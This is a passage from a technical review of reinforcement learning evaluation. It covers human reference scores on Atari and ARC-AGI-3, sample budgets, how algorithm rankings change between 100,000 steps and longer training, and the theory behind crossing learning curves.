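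People also needed much less play when they had information from outside the game. In Tsividis and colleagues' study, people who had read the game's original manual scored 1,848 points in their first episode, and people who had watched a video of about 90 seconds scored 1,144. Other players needed about five minutes to gain a similar advantage.

Not everyone considers it fair to compare how quickly people and agents learn. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) compared people with Double DQN and Rainbow on 90 games and found that the agents learned orders of magnitude more slowly. The paper calls this unsurprising, because these algorithms are not designed to use the background knowledge that people bring.

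Human learning shows that a player with the right prior knowledge can learn these games in minutes, but not how much play a network with no prior knowledge should need. The two-hour limit is therefore best understood as an ambitious target.

Systems that bring prior knowledge have now caught up in some games. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best general model scored 0.50%. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% at a cost of $26,000, using a standard harness that lets a model keep notes. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra in December, with a special adapter from its provider. Both set-ups differ from the original, which may explain part of the rise.

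A game's format can also affect how people and models compare. *DiG-bench* (2026) recast the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text, as closely as the puzzles allowed. On these versions, the median was 24 steps per level for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23 for people. People naturally see a grid of coloured cells as objects, while a language model has had more practice with text. Some of the human lead on the original games may therefore come from how they present information.

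### The human reference score

The tester's scores, which define "human-level" in Atari, are not fixed, and accounts differ on how the tester played after practising. Tsividis and colleagues describe an average over 20 episodes lasting more than five minutes, while *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* describes 30 sessions of up to five minutes in Frostbite.

Human reference scores also differ between papers. For Alien, the 2015 DQN paper gives 6,875 and Schwarzer and colleagues use 7,127.7, which only changes BBF's normalised score from 0.142 to 0.137. The choice matters more in Pong, where the 2013 paper by Mnih and colleagues gives −3, the median after about two hours of play, and the reference now in use is 14.6. An agent that wins as many points as it loses scores 0. With random play at −20.7, its normalised score is 1.17 (superhuman) against the older figure and 0.59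 (well below human level) against the newer one.

Episode length can further distort the comparison. Toromanoff and colleagues note that a good agent never dies in easy games such as Enduro, so its score grows roughly in proportion to its allowed playing time. Many papers let agents play for 30 minutes. If the human tester's sessions stopped after five minutes, an equally skilled agent could score about six times as much in such a game.

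All of these references are far below the best that people can do. Toromanoff and colleagues collected world records for 58 games and put them on the human-normalised scale. The median record is about 44 times the tester's level, while Rainbow's median after 200 million frames is about 2. When scores are measured against the records instead, Rainbow's median falls to about 4%, and Rainbow beats the record in only two games. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) also argues that agents are far from superhuman, and that learning speed should count in deciding whether an agent is superhuman.

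World records are better than the tester's scores for judging claims of superhuman play, but they suit a sample-limited regime poorly. Record holders may play a single game for several hours and have presumably practised for far more than two hours. The tester practised for a short, known time, and so is a more suitable comparison for an agent with 111 minutes of play, as long as "human-level" means only matching a person with that much practice.

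ARC-AGI-3 uses a more careful human reference, though it too depends on which players are counted. Ten members of the public try each game, and the baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, so people who gave up do not affect it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve all of the games means that at least two of the ten finished each one, and a typical individual would score below 100%.

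### Limits fitted to current agents

Bard and colleagues set the sample limit for Hanabi at a point where Rainbow already did reasonably well. This choice makes sense because the benchmark cannot distinguish agents if the budget is so small that they all play almost at random, or so large that they all reach the top score.

A limit chosen this way depends on the agents it is used to evaluate. Suppose an algorithm B needs 150 million steps before its score begins to rise, then overtakes Rainbow at 300 million. B would look worthless under a limit of 100 million steps, which was chosen only because Rainbow's curve had risen by then. If the leading agent of 2019 had learned more slowly, the limit would presumably have been higher, and B might have won. A good score for Rainbow in this regime is therefore partly a result of how the limit was chosen.

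Benchmark designers can also fix the budget first and fit the games to it. Cobbe and colleagues set the number of steps in Procgen, then adjusted the games until standard agents made significant progress within that budget. For Atari 100k, Kaiser and colleagues fixed the budget and kept only games in which SimPLe or Rainbow did better than random play after 100,000 steps. Both methods, like fitting the budget to the games, favour algorithms whose learning curves resemble those of the agents used for calibration.

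ARC-AGI-3 avoids this circularity because its limit comes from people, but it has another. The foundation kept only games that passed a test of being easy for humans, which partly built in a human lead over the first AI systems.

A limit fitted to current agents also becomes outdated. Schwarzer and colleagues ask whether Atari 100k is still useful now that EfficientZero and BBF have reached the tester's level on average. They propose keeping the two hours of play but using 55 games with sticky actions and raising the target to the score that Rainbow reaches after its full training.

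## Evidence that rankings change with the budget

A ranking reversal occurs when one algorithm beats another at one budget but loses to it at another, as when the invented agents A and B swapped places at 300,000 environment steps. Finding a reversal requires running both algorithms at both budgets, which few studies have done. Some of these studies found reversals, and others found that the leading algorithm stayed ahead. In several cases, the result depends on how the researchers configured the agents.

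### SimPLe, PPO and Rainbow

Kaiser and colleagues also trained SimPLe with budgets from 20,000 steps to 1 million. At 100,000 steps it was well ahead of PPO, which it uses to train its policy, and scored higher in 29 of 36 games. SimPLe kept improving up to about 500,000 steps, but at that budget PPO matched it on average.

PPO was still learning at 500,000 steps, and it scored higher at 1 million in 32 of the 35 games that have both scores. SimPLe had stopped improving, so PPO was probably ahead by 1 million steps. Kaiser and colleagues suspect that extra computation would help SimPLe even more at larger budgets than it did at 100,000 steps. If so, PPO would need more steps to catch up with a version of SimPLe that had more computation.

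Kaiser and colleagues also started PPO from the policy that SimPLe had learned in 100,000 steps. This gave PPO a head start but a lower final score. The researchers think the cause is poor exploration. SimPLe is designed to score as high as possible at 100,000 steps, and by then its policy takes few random actions, so PPO encounters little that is new when it continues from that policy. Preparing an agent for a small budget can therefore limit its later performance.

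The same scores show a sharper reversal between PPO and Rainbow. The table gives the number of games in which each scores higher.

| Environment steps | PPO ahead | Rainbow ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 23 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 9 | 27 |
| 1 million | 10 | 25 |

The last row has 35 games because PPO has no score for Atlantis at 1 million steps. In Qbert, PPO scored 363 points to Rainbow's 236 at 100,000 steps, but only 758 to Rainbow's 4,242 at 500,000. A study's ranking of the two on this game would therefore have depended on which of these budgets it used.

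Some of the early leads are tiny, such as 291.0 against 290.6 in Alien. Rainbow's slow start is also partly due to its settings. Kaiser and colleagues tuned Rainbow by its score in Pong after 1 million steps, and the settings they chose had it collect 20,000 steps before its first update, a fifth of the smallest budget in the table. When other researchers retuned Rainbow for 100,000 steps, it tied with SimPLe, with each ahead in 13 of 26 games. The reversal between PPO and Rainbow holds for these configurations but may not hold in general.

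### Leads that fade and leads that last

Schwarzer and colleagues ran a cleaner test by changing only how long the agents trained. They compared BBF with SPR and SR-SPR, the two earlier agents it builds on. SPR is a version of Rainbow that also learns to predict its own internal representation of future screens. SR-SPR adds periodic resets, which push part of the network back towards random values so that it does not stay overfitted to its earliest experience. All three were designed for 100,000 steps of training.

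Schwarzer and colleagues trained BBF, SPR and SR-SPR for 1 million steps on 55 games with sticky actions, at a replay ratio of 2. SPR and SR-SPR stagnated, as earlier work had found many sample-efficient agents do when trained for longer than their designers intended, and SR-SPR's lead over SPR had faded by 1 million steps. BBF stayed ahead of both throughout. It matched DQN's final score before 200,000 steps, and by 1 million steps it matched the score Rainbow reaches after 20 million.

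Ranking the three agents at 100,000 steps would have correctly predicted BBF's place at 1 million steps, but it would have overstated the value of SR-SPR's resets. The experiment ends at 2% of the customary 50 million steps, so it does not show whether BBF would still beat Rainbow at 50 million.

The ranking also held fairly well in a set of simulated control tasks. The 2020 paper *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* introduced DrQ, an agent that trains on randomly shifted copies of its images, and compared it with several rivals on six tasks at 100,000 and 500,000 steps. The paper calls the larger budget "asymptotic", although it is a hundredth of the usual budget in Atari research. Among the agents that learn from images, DrQ came first in all six tasks at 500,000 steps and in five at 100,000.

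The exception was Cheetah Run, in which a simulated animal learns to run. The agent SLAC led DrQ by 391 to 344 at 100,000 steps but trailed by 629 to 660 at 500,000. SLAC had also used 100,000 exploration steps not counted in the reported budget, so it had taken about twice as many steps as DrQ at the smaller budget and only a fifth more at the larger one. This difference may explain the whole reversal.

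### Improvements that appear only in longer runs

A change to an algorithm can make no difference at a small budget and a large one later. Obando-Ceron, Courville and Castro (2024), in *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network*, found this with pruning, which removes the network weights closest to zero while the agent trains. They began pruning a fifth of the way through training and stopped at four fifths, by which time 95% of the weights were gone. The share removed by time t is

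share(t) = 0.95 · [ 1 − (1 − (t − t₀) / (t₁ − t₀))³ ]

where t₀ and t₁ are the start and end of pruning. Halfway through training the formula gives 0.95 · (1 − 0.5³), or 83%, so most of the pruning happens early.

In longer runs on 15 games, pruned versions of DQN and Rainbow with widened networks scored close to 60% and 50% higher, respectively, than the original agents. The researchers then pruned two agents built for Atari 100k: data-efficient Rainbow (DER), which is Rainbow with settings chosen for fast early learning, and DrQ(ε), a retuned DrQ. Pruning helped neither agent at 100,000 steps, but both gained significantly from it when trained for longer. Plain DrQ(ε) got worse with long training, but the pruned version did not.

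The paper is inconsistent about the length of the longer runs. The main text gives it as 40 million environment interactions, but the caption to the same results and the description of the set-up give it as 40 million frames. Frames must be right, because the set-up contrasts the number with the standard 200 million, which is a count of frames. The longer runs were therefore 10 million steps, or 100 times the Atari 100k budget.

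The effect of batch size also depends on the budget. *Small batch deep reinforcement learning* (2023) varied the number of records per update in DER, DrQ(ε) and SPR, with six runs on each of the 26 games. Batch size made little difference at 100,000 steps but much more at 7.5 million steps (30 million frames), where smaller batches let the agents keep improving.

A small budget can hide a difference between agents as well as reverse it. Agents with pruning or small batches roughly tied with the originals on Atari 100k, so neither case is a full reversal, but a researcher who tested only at that budget would reasonably have dropped both ideas.

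Averages can also hide reversals in single games. *Return-Based Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared RCRL, which gives Rainbow an extra learning task based on returns, with a Rainbow baseline on five games. RCRL won four of the five at both 100,000 and 1.5 million steps, but it lost a different game each time. In Assault, it trailed narrowly at 100,000 steps (569.6 against 576.2) and led clearly at 1.5 million (757.9 against 572.5). In Asterix, it led by 799 to 697 at 100,000 steps and trailed by 1,306.7 to 1,370 at 1.5 million. Its lead in Bank Heist grew from 12% to 114%. With only five games, the Assault and Asterix reversals could be partly luck.

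Rankings seem to change less once budgets are large. In the pruning study, Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that the differences between algorithms at 40 million frames were mostly the same as at 100 million. The reversals described so far occur between 100,000 and about 10 million steps, the range that separates Atari 100k from the older benchmark.

### The monotonicity assumption

Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, argues that a whole line of research has overlooked this. Many papers on Atari 100k introduce a new algorithm, show that it beats Rainbow or a close relative, and conclude that it is the best available at that budget. Spelled out, the argument runs:

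1. The algorithm that is best at 200 million frames is also the best existing algorithm at 100,000 steps.
2. The new algorithm beats it at 100,000 steps.
3. Therefore the new algorithm is the best at 100,000 steps.

Researchers measure whether a new algorithm beats Rainbow at 100,000 steps, but they usually take for granted that the order of algorithms at one budget holds at other budgets. Korkmaz calls this the monotonicity assumption and finds it in the papers on SimPLe, DrQ, DER, SPR and EfficientZero, among others. If it is false, a new algorithm can beat Rainbow at 100,000 steps and still lose to an older algorithm that nobody ran.

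### Seven algorithms at two budgets

Korkmaz tested the assumption by training seven value-based algorithms for 100,000 steps on the 26 games, and also ran algorithms for 200 million frames. Most of the seven are the Rainbow ingredients and quantile methods described earlier. "Prioritised" below means DQN with replay that favours steps with large errors.

Korkmaz plots the long runs as curves and gives no table of scores. The last column therefore uses medians over 57 games from two earlier papers, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017), which introduced QR-DQN, and *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced IQN. The other columns show Korkmaz's scores at 100,000 steps. The 20th percentile is the score that the weakest fifth of the games fall below.

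| Algorithm | Median, 100k steps | Mean, 100k steps | 20th percentile, 100k steps | Median, 200M frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling | 0.230 | 0.292 | 0.076 | 1.51 |
| C51 | 0.094 | 0.311 | 0.027 | 1.78 |
| Double DQN | 0.092 | 0.317 | 0.034 | 1.18 |
| Prioritised | 0.084 | 0.279 | 0.027 | 1.24 |
| QR-DQN | 0.082 | 0.217 | 0.019 | 1.93 |
| IQN | 0.053 | 0.205 | 0.009 | 2.18 |
| DQN | 0.048 | 0.154 | 0.003 | 0.79 |

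IQN ranks first at 200 million frames but second to last at 100,000 steps. The dueling network, from 2016, ranks fourth at 200 million frames, but its median at 100,000 steps is more than twice that of any other algorithm in the table. Korkmaz also reports that algorithms that learn a distribution of returns need orders of magnitude more steps to match the dueling network's performance at 100,000 steps.

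Of the 21 pairs the seven algorithms form, 11 change order between the median at 200 million frames and the median at 100,000 steps. DQN comes last both times, and without it 11 of the remaining 15 pairs change order. Korkmaz concludes that asymptotic performance carries no relevant information about performance with little data. Among these algorithms, though, a good result at 200 million frames tends to predict a poor one at 100,000 steps. Seven algorithms are too few to establish a rule, and several of the gaps at 100,000 steps are smaller than the measurement error.

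The comparison across the table is also rough. The published medians cover 57 games instead of 26 and use each agent's best score during training, which favors agents whose scores fluctuate. The QR-DQN paper reports a median of 2.11 for QR-DQN, while the IQN paper, which averages three runs, reports 1.93. The order of the agents is the same with either figure.

Korkmaz supports the experiments with a theorem that, in a simplified learning problem, a smaller model does better than a larger one with little data and worse with plenty of data.

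### How firm is the lead of the dueling network?

Double DQN and C51 have higher means (0.317 and 0.311) than the dueling network (0.292), but these gaps are about as large as the standard errors (0.020 for Double DQN and C51, 0.006 for dueling), so the three are effectively tied on the mean. The dueling network clearly leads on the median and the 20th percentile, which means that it does better in typical and low-scoring games but not in the games with very high scores.

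Among the three distributional algorithms, C51 beats QR-DQN and QR-DQN beats IQN at 100,000 steps on the median, the mean and the 20th percentile. At 200 million frames, the order is reversed on both the published medians and means. This is a stronger result than the one about dueling, although it gets less attention in the paper.

A larger worry is that Korkmaz gave all the algorithms the hyperparameters from the DrQ paper in the 100,000-step runs. These may suit plain dueling better than IQN, because DrQ's underlying agent is a DQN with a dueling network, double Q-learning and targets that add up ten rewards. For example, DrQ's learning rate is 0.0001, twice the rate chosen for QR-DQN after tuning on five games. IQN also has its own setting, the number of random samples it uses in each update, and in the IQN paper, raising this number kept improving scores over the first 10 million frames.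 An IQN tuned for 100,000 steps might therefore rank higher.

However, DrQ took most of its settings from OTRainbow, a retuned Rainbow that learns a distribution of returns as C51 does, so the settings had already been used with a distributional algorithm. The selection of the 26 games, which partly depended on Rainbow's scores, should also have helped C51, the algorithm in the table most similar to Rainbow, rather than dueling.

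The 200-million-frame runs used a separate set of hyperparameters, so Korkmaz compares algorithms configured for each budget, whereas Schwarzer and colleagues followed one configuration as it trained for longer. Korkmaz's comparison helps a researcher choose an algorithm for a small budget, but it does not show that one agent's learning curve crosses another's.

### What DrQ gained

Korkmaz's main example of the damage is DrQ. According to Korkmaz, the DrQ paper reported gains of 82% over DER and 35% over OTRainbow, but DrQ gains only 11% over plain dueling in a direct comparison. Plain dueling scores 15% higher than a later re-run of DrQ by Agarwal and colleagues. On this account, most of the apparent benefit of shifting the images came from choosing the right base algorithm.

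The 2020 version of the DrQ paper only partly supports this. It reports a median of 0.268 for DrQ, which gives the following gains over other agents. The score for plain dueling comes from Korkmaz, and the others come from the DrQ paper.

| Compared with | Median | DrQ's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient DQN | 0.058 | 362% |
| DER | 0.161 | 66% |
| OTRainbow | 0.204 | 31% |
| Plain dueling | 0.230 | 16% |
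| CURL | 0.248 | 8% |

The gains over DER and OTRainbow are smaller than the ones Korkmaz quotes, possibly because Korkmaz used the later conference version. The original paper already showed that DrQ was only slightly ahead of the strongest competing agent, CURL, which was also designed for Atari 100k. DrQ's gain over dueling was larger.

The first row matters most. The DrQ paper compares DrQ with Efficient DQN, its base agent without the shifted images, although Korkmaz writes that the paper did not compare DrQ with its underlying algorithm. Efficient DQN's median of 0.058 is a quarter of the 0.230 that Korkmaz measured for plain dueling with DrQ's settings. The two agents should be similar, since Efficient DQN is also a dueling network, but their medians differ by almost as much as those of the best and worst algorithms in Korkmaz's table.

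The cause could be a difference in the software, the multi-step targets, or some other detail. Until someone finds it, the benefit of shifting the images could be from 11% to more than fourfold, depending on whose dueling network is the baseline. The finding that dueling beats DER also depends on whose network is used, because Efficient DQN loses to DER by a wide margin.

Small gaps in these medians also deserve caution. Dueling's 15% lead over the re-run of DrQ is about 0.03 points, and Agarwal and colleagues found that SPR's median differed by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100.

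### Did earlier papers rely on the assumption?

Korkmaz's description loosely fits some of the earlier work. Kaiser and colleagues chose Rainbow because it represented the state of the art in Q-learning for Atari. But they tuned it for sample efficiency because, as they noted, earlier methods had generally not been tested with such small budgets. They evidently did not expect the standard version to keep its rank.

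Later papers had better baselines. The DrQ paper compared DrQ with DER, OTRainbow, CURL and SimPLe, agents that researchers had built or retuned for about 100,000 steps. Beating these agents is direct evidence about performance at the small budget, and it doesn't depend on assuming that the best algorithm at 200 million frames is also the best at 100,000 steps.

A weaker form of the assumption remains, since researchers mostly chose to retune Rainbow because of its scores in long runs. Tuning a Rainbow variant doesn't show how well a tuned dueling network would do. Korkmaz's recommendation to include the basic algorithms in every comparison is therefore sensible, even if the number for dueling turns out to be too high.

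Before Korkmaz's paper, *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) had already criticized the choice of baselines. After changing how existing algorithms trained, it argued that standard DQN-type agents can learn from much less data than people assumed, and that newer methods gave only an illusion of efficiency. Korkmaz adds that the choice among existing algorithms also matters.

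The practical stakes are smaller today than the paper suggests. A median of 0.230 would have made plain dueling competitive in 2020, but the medians of BBF and EfficientZero are four to five times as high. Leaving out the dueling network may have misled researchers about why DrQ worked, but it does not cast doubt on the current leaders. No reply to Korkmaz seems to have been published since the paper came out in March 2026.

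### Newer papers and several budgets

The recent paper *JAXtari* reports both intermediate and final returns for PPO in runs of up to 100 million steps, twice the customary budget. In a substantial fraction of the games, the learning curves flattened well before the end. A larger budget can change the order of two agents in a game only if at least one of them is still improving, which is the case in nearly all games at 100,000 steps.

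Other papers still use a single budget. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) ranks its agent against DER, DrQ, BBF and others on the 26 games at 100,000 steps. Its baselines were designed for that budget, so the ranking does not depend on the monotonicity assumption, but it is weak evidence of how the same agents would rank after 1 million steps.

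Computing time is one reason for stopping early. In a hyperparameter study, Obando-Ceron and colleagues needed 2 to 4 hours per run at 100,000 steps and one to two days at 40 million frames, on the same type of GPU. Five runs on each of 26 games would take about 11 to 22 GPU-days per algorithm at the small budget and 130 to 260 at the large one. The 1-million-step test that Schwarzer and colleagues ran takes much less computing time than the 40-million-frame budget, and was long enough to show SR-SPR losing its lead.

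## Why learning curves cross

Two learning curves cross when one agent learns faster but the other eventually performs better. Several design choices trade learning speed against final performance: the size of the model, what it predicts, how far ahead its targets look, whether the agent practises in a simulated game, how often it reuses its data, and how long it explores. Researchers have isolated the effects of how far ahead the targets look and how often data is reused fairly well, by changing one setting and keeping the rest of the agent fixed. Support for the others comes mostly from theory or from comparisons of agents that differ in several ways at once.

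### Larger models need more data

A model with few adjustable weights needs little data to fit, but may be too simple to represent the right answer. Adding weights can bring it closer to that answer, but increases the data it needs. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues, 2020) makes this trade-off precise for linear models, in which Q(s, a) is a weighted sum of d features, numbers that describe the state and the action.

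They measure regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best possible policy, added up over all K episodes of play. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of steps per episode, the regret of their algorithm is at most

d√K + √d · I · K

I is the inherent Bellman error, which measures how badly the model fits the problem. Each Q-function the model can represent gives an exact Q-learning target. I is the largest gap between such a target and the model's closest match to it, over all these Q-functions and all states and actions.

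Both terms come from the error in a single prediction. After k episodes, this error is typically about √(d/k) · (√d + √k · I). The factor √(d/k) reflects how little the agent has seen of the relevant features, √d is the effect of random rewards and next states, and √k · I is the effect of the misfit. Multiplying out gives d/√k + √d · I. As the agent plays, d/√k shrinks but √d · I stays the same. Summing over K episodes gives the bound, up to a constant.

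The table applies the formula to a small, crude model and a larger, more accurate one.

| Episodes | d = 10, I = 0.02 | d = 40, I = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,632 | 4,063 |
| 278,000 | about 22,850 | about 22,850 |
| 1,000,000 | 73,246 | 46,325 |

After 10,000 episodes, the small model has lost 1,000 to noise and 632 to misfit. By a million episodes, these losses have grown to 10,000 and 63,246, and the larger model is well ahead. The crossing at 278,000 episodes is only an illustration, because the hidden constants would move it.

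Zanette and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can beat this rate on every problem of this kind once K is above roughly d². Their algorithm, ELEANOR, reaches the rate in theory but is hard to run efficiently.

### Korkmaz's theorem

Korkmaz uses this bound to prove that rankings can reverse. Take a model with d_α features and a smaller one with d_β = d_α^(1 − ε/2), for any ε above 0. There are then two thresholds, K_low and K_high, and two values of I, the larger one for the smaller model, such that:

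- Below K_low, one algorithm has regret of at most R on every problem in the small model's class, while every algorithm has regret of at least about d_β^(ε/2) · R on some problem in the large model's class.
- Above K_high, the large model's class has the advantage, by a factor of at least about d_α^ε.

The proof sets the errors so that noise dominates the small model's regret below K_low and misfit dominates both models' regret above K_high. With d_α = 100 and ε = 0.5, the small model has about 32 features, K_low is 100,000 episodes and K_high is 100 million. The small model's advantage below K_low is a factor of about 2.4, and the large model's advantage above K_high is a factor of 10. The theorem gives no ranking between the two thresholds. The first half of the theorem also requires K to be above roughly d_α², here 10,000, because the lower bound of Zanette and colleagues does not hold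 below that. At this size, logarithms and constants could cancel the factor of 2.4.

This is a sound formal example of a reversal, but it differs from a comparison of two agents on Pong in two ways. The theorem is about the worst case. Every algorithm does badly on some problem in a class, though a particular game may be easier. The theorem also compares two classes of problems. Korkmaz treats the problems as one environment seen through two models, because they all have the same transitions up to renaming. But the problem on which the large model does badly need not be one on which the small model does well.

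Regret also differs from a benchmark score because it counts every loss during training. If regret followed the formula exactly, the larger model in the table would begin to lose less per episode than the smaller one near episode 69,000, a quarter of the way to the point where their regret curves cross. It would need the remaining episodes to make up for its early losses. A score measured at the end of training is closer to the loss per episode, so the crossing would appear earlier on a benchmark.

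The argument is weakest where it moves from linear models to neural networks. A neural network learns its own features, so it has no fixed d, and the number of weights is a poor substitute. Schwarzer and colleagues varied the width of the networks in their agents at 100,000 steps. BBF kept improving up to four times the standard width, while SR-SPR peaked at one to two times. In both agents, the older three-layer network did worse than a 15-layer one, although it had about 50% more weights. Larger networks can therefore perform better with very little data if the rest of the agent suits them. Pruning results do not fit the simple account either, since removing 95% of the weights helped agents in long runs and made no difference in short ones.

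### Is a distribution harder to learn than an average?

C51, QR-DQN and IQN learn the whole distribution of returns, and Korkmaz argues that this takes more samples than learning the average return. The argument rests on two propositions that use total variation distance, the share of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into another.

The first proposition is that when two actions' true average returns differ by ε, some distribution within a distance of ε from the better action's true distribution has an average no higher than the other action's. For example, if action A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, action B gives 1 with probability 0.5, and both otherwise give 0, then an estimate that moves 0.1 of A's probability from 1 to 0 makes the two look equal. Korkmaz concludes that an agent must learn the distribution to within ε to rank the actions correctly.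 When the distribution is over k fixed values, as in C51, this takes about k/ε² samples, or 5,100 with 51 values and ε = 0.1.

The second proposition covers quantile methods such as QR-DQN, which must also learn where the outcomes lie. Learning a distribution of N equally weighted points at unknown positions to within ε takes at least on the order of M/ε² samples, for any M from 2 to N with M < 4Nε. With N = 200 and ε = 0.1, M can be as high as 79, so the bound is on the order of 7,900 samples.

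The propositions are weaker support than they seem, because an error of ε can reverse the order of the actions but usually need not. An agent that records a few hundred returns for each action will estimate a 51-value distribution only roughly, but the average of those returns may already be accurate, because the error of an average shrinks with the number of samples at a rate that does not depend on the number of possible values. Ranking the actions in the example takes on the order of 1/ε², or 100, samples of each.

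Total variation is also a very strict measure. If an estimate puts every outcome 0.01 too high, its total variation distance from the truth can be 1, the maximum, while its average is off by only 0.01. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Rowland, Wenliang and colleagues, 2024) uses the Wasserstein distance, which takes into account how far the probability has to move. It proves that learning the distribution then takes essentially no more samples than learning the average. For both, the number needed from each state grows as 1/(ε²(1 − γ)³), up to logarithms. The best earlier guarantee for distributions required more samples by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

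This result applies to a table of states, a fixed policy, and a simulator that can supply samples from any state. It leaves open whether learning distributions requires more data when an agent uses a neural network to learn them from its own play.

The Atari scores only partly fit Korkmaz's account. The cleanest test compares DQN, which learns only averages, with the distributional agents. At 100,000 steps, C51, QR-DQN and IQN all beat DQN on the median, the mean and the 20th percentile, which is hard to explain if distributions need far more data. The dueling network does beat all three on the median, but it differs from them in architecture as well as in what it predicts. BBF, which descends from Rainbow, also learns a distribution and is among the best agents at this budget. The propositions do fit the order within the distributional family, where C51, with its fixed values, leads early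 and trails IQN later.

Distributional training may help for a reason unrelated to sample counts. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) cites work on Atari by Farebrother and colleagues, who replaced the usual squared error with a categorical loss, which treats value prediction as choosing among bins. The categorical loss did better only when the game had random action noise, and Farebrother and colleagues attribute the improvement to less overfitting on noisy targets.

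### Longer targets learn fast and settle worse

Q-learning's target uses one real reward and then relies on the agent's own estimate. An n-step target adds up n real rewards first:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ · max Q(sₙ, a)

In the three-state corridor described earlier, a three-step target would have set all three estimates correctly after one walk instead of three. Longer targets depend less on the agent's estimates, which helps while those estimates are poor. But they also sum more random rewards, which makes them noisier, and the noise matters more once the estimates are good.

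Kearns and Singh (2000), in *"Bias-Variance" Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates*, proved an upper bound on the error that shows both effects. They study an agent that evaluates a fixed policy in phases, with m fresh runs of play from every state in each phase. If the largest error is 1 at the start, then after t phases it is at most

(1 − γⁿᵗ) / (1 − γ) · √(3 log(n/δ) / m) + γⁿᵗ

where δ is a small probability that the bound fails. The last term is what remains of the initial error, which disappears faster with a larger n. The square root is the effect of noise, which grows with n. Kearns and Singh plot the bound for m = 3,000, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, and these settings give the following values.

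| Phases | n = 1 | n = 3 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 40 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

Under the bound, ten-step targets are best after one phase, three-step targets after five and ten, and one-step targets after 40, which suggests starting with a large n and reducing it. Kearns and Singh tested this on a ring of five states, averaging 5,000 runs. Learning was faster with longer targets but settled at a higher error, and a schedule that decreased n beat every fixed n.

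Agents with a replay buffer have a further reason to avoid long targets. The rewards in a stored n-step sequence came from an older version of the agent, which sometimes moved at random, so they do not measure what the current policy would earn. Rainbow does not correct for this mismatch. According to *Adaptive Trade-Offs in Off-Policy Learning* (2019), uncorrected targets have less variance, but learning settles on less accurate values, an error that more data does not remove.

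BBF lowers n from 10 to 3 over the first 10,000 updates after each network reset, a schedule that Schwarzer and colleagues base on the result of Kearns and Singh. The reset makes the estimates poor again, so long targets are useful for a while. Over the same updates, BBF raises the discount factor from 0.97 to 0.997, so the weight of a reward 100 steps ahead rises from 0.05 to 0.74. In tests with 15 runs on each of the 26 games, decreasing n worked better than fixing it at 3 (Rainbow's default) or at 10 (the usual choice for Atari 100k). The rising discount factor also beat a fixed one.

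These tests isolate the schedule, but only at a single budget. Other experiments followed agents for longer. *Understanding Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared several values of n in six algorithms, and 20-step targets gave the best performance early and overall. By the end of training, all values of 3 or more did about equally well. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) found that ten-step targets lowered the final score in one simulated control task, Cheetah Run, for agents trained on randomly altered images. In Quadruped Run, ten-step targets helped a little at first and then finished level with three-step targets. The early gain from longer targets is well supported, but whether they hurt later depends on the task.

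### Learned models and their errors

SimPLe's early lead over PPO had disappeared by 500,000 steps. Kaiser and colleagues say that model-based agents commonly improve faster at first but reach a lower final level than model-free agents.

The usual explanation is that the model's errors build up. A model that predicts each frame from its previous predictions carries every mistake into the next step. If each step were right 99% of the time, a simulated game would stay fully correct for 25 steps with probability 0.78, for 100 steps with probability 0.37, and for 1,000 steps with probability near zero. An agent trained in such a simulation learns to play a game that differs from the real one.

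To limit this, Kaiser and colleagues replaced some of the model's real input frames with its own predictions during training, so that it would learn to handle them. They also restarted the simulation every 50 steps from a real state drawn from the buffer. Runs of 25 steps worked about as well, and runs of 100 slightly worse. In the game Seaquest, 1,000-step runs without these restarts did much worse. But 50 steps is only about three seconds of play, so the agent learns about later consequences only through its own value estimate, which SimPLe adds to the last reward of each run.

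Model error may have caused SimPLe's lead to fade, but this is less certain. Kaiser and colleagues expect better models to raise the final scores, but they did not test a better model at the larger budgets. The lack of exploration described below is another possible cause.

van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, question the early advantage as well. They regard a replay buffer as a kind of model, since looking up a stored state and action gives exactly what happened next. A learned model that only generates next steps from stored states is at best as accurate, so it should not help an agent learn better than replay does. On this view, SimPLe learned quickly because it did a great deal of computation per real step, which a replay agent can also do. The tie between SimPLe and a retuned Rainbow at 100,000 steps supports them.

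They also compared replay with two kinds of model in a small grid of four rooms where the agent must find a goal. A forward model predicts the next state, and a backward model predicts the state and action that came before. The backward model did about as well as replay early on and slightly worse later. The forward model started more slowly and caught up with replay after 2,000 episodes. When the researchers sent 20% of moves to a random neighbouring square, the agent with the forward model never reached the best policy. They suspect that their model drew the next state and the reward separately, producing combinations that could not occur in the real grid.

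Van Hasselt and colleagues explain why errors in a backward model do less harm than errors in a forward model. An inaccurate forward model gives real states false values, which the agent then acts on, while an inaccurate backward model mostly changes the values of states that do not exist.

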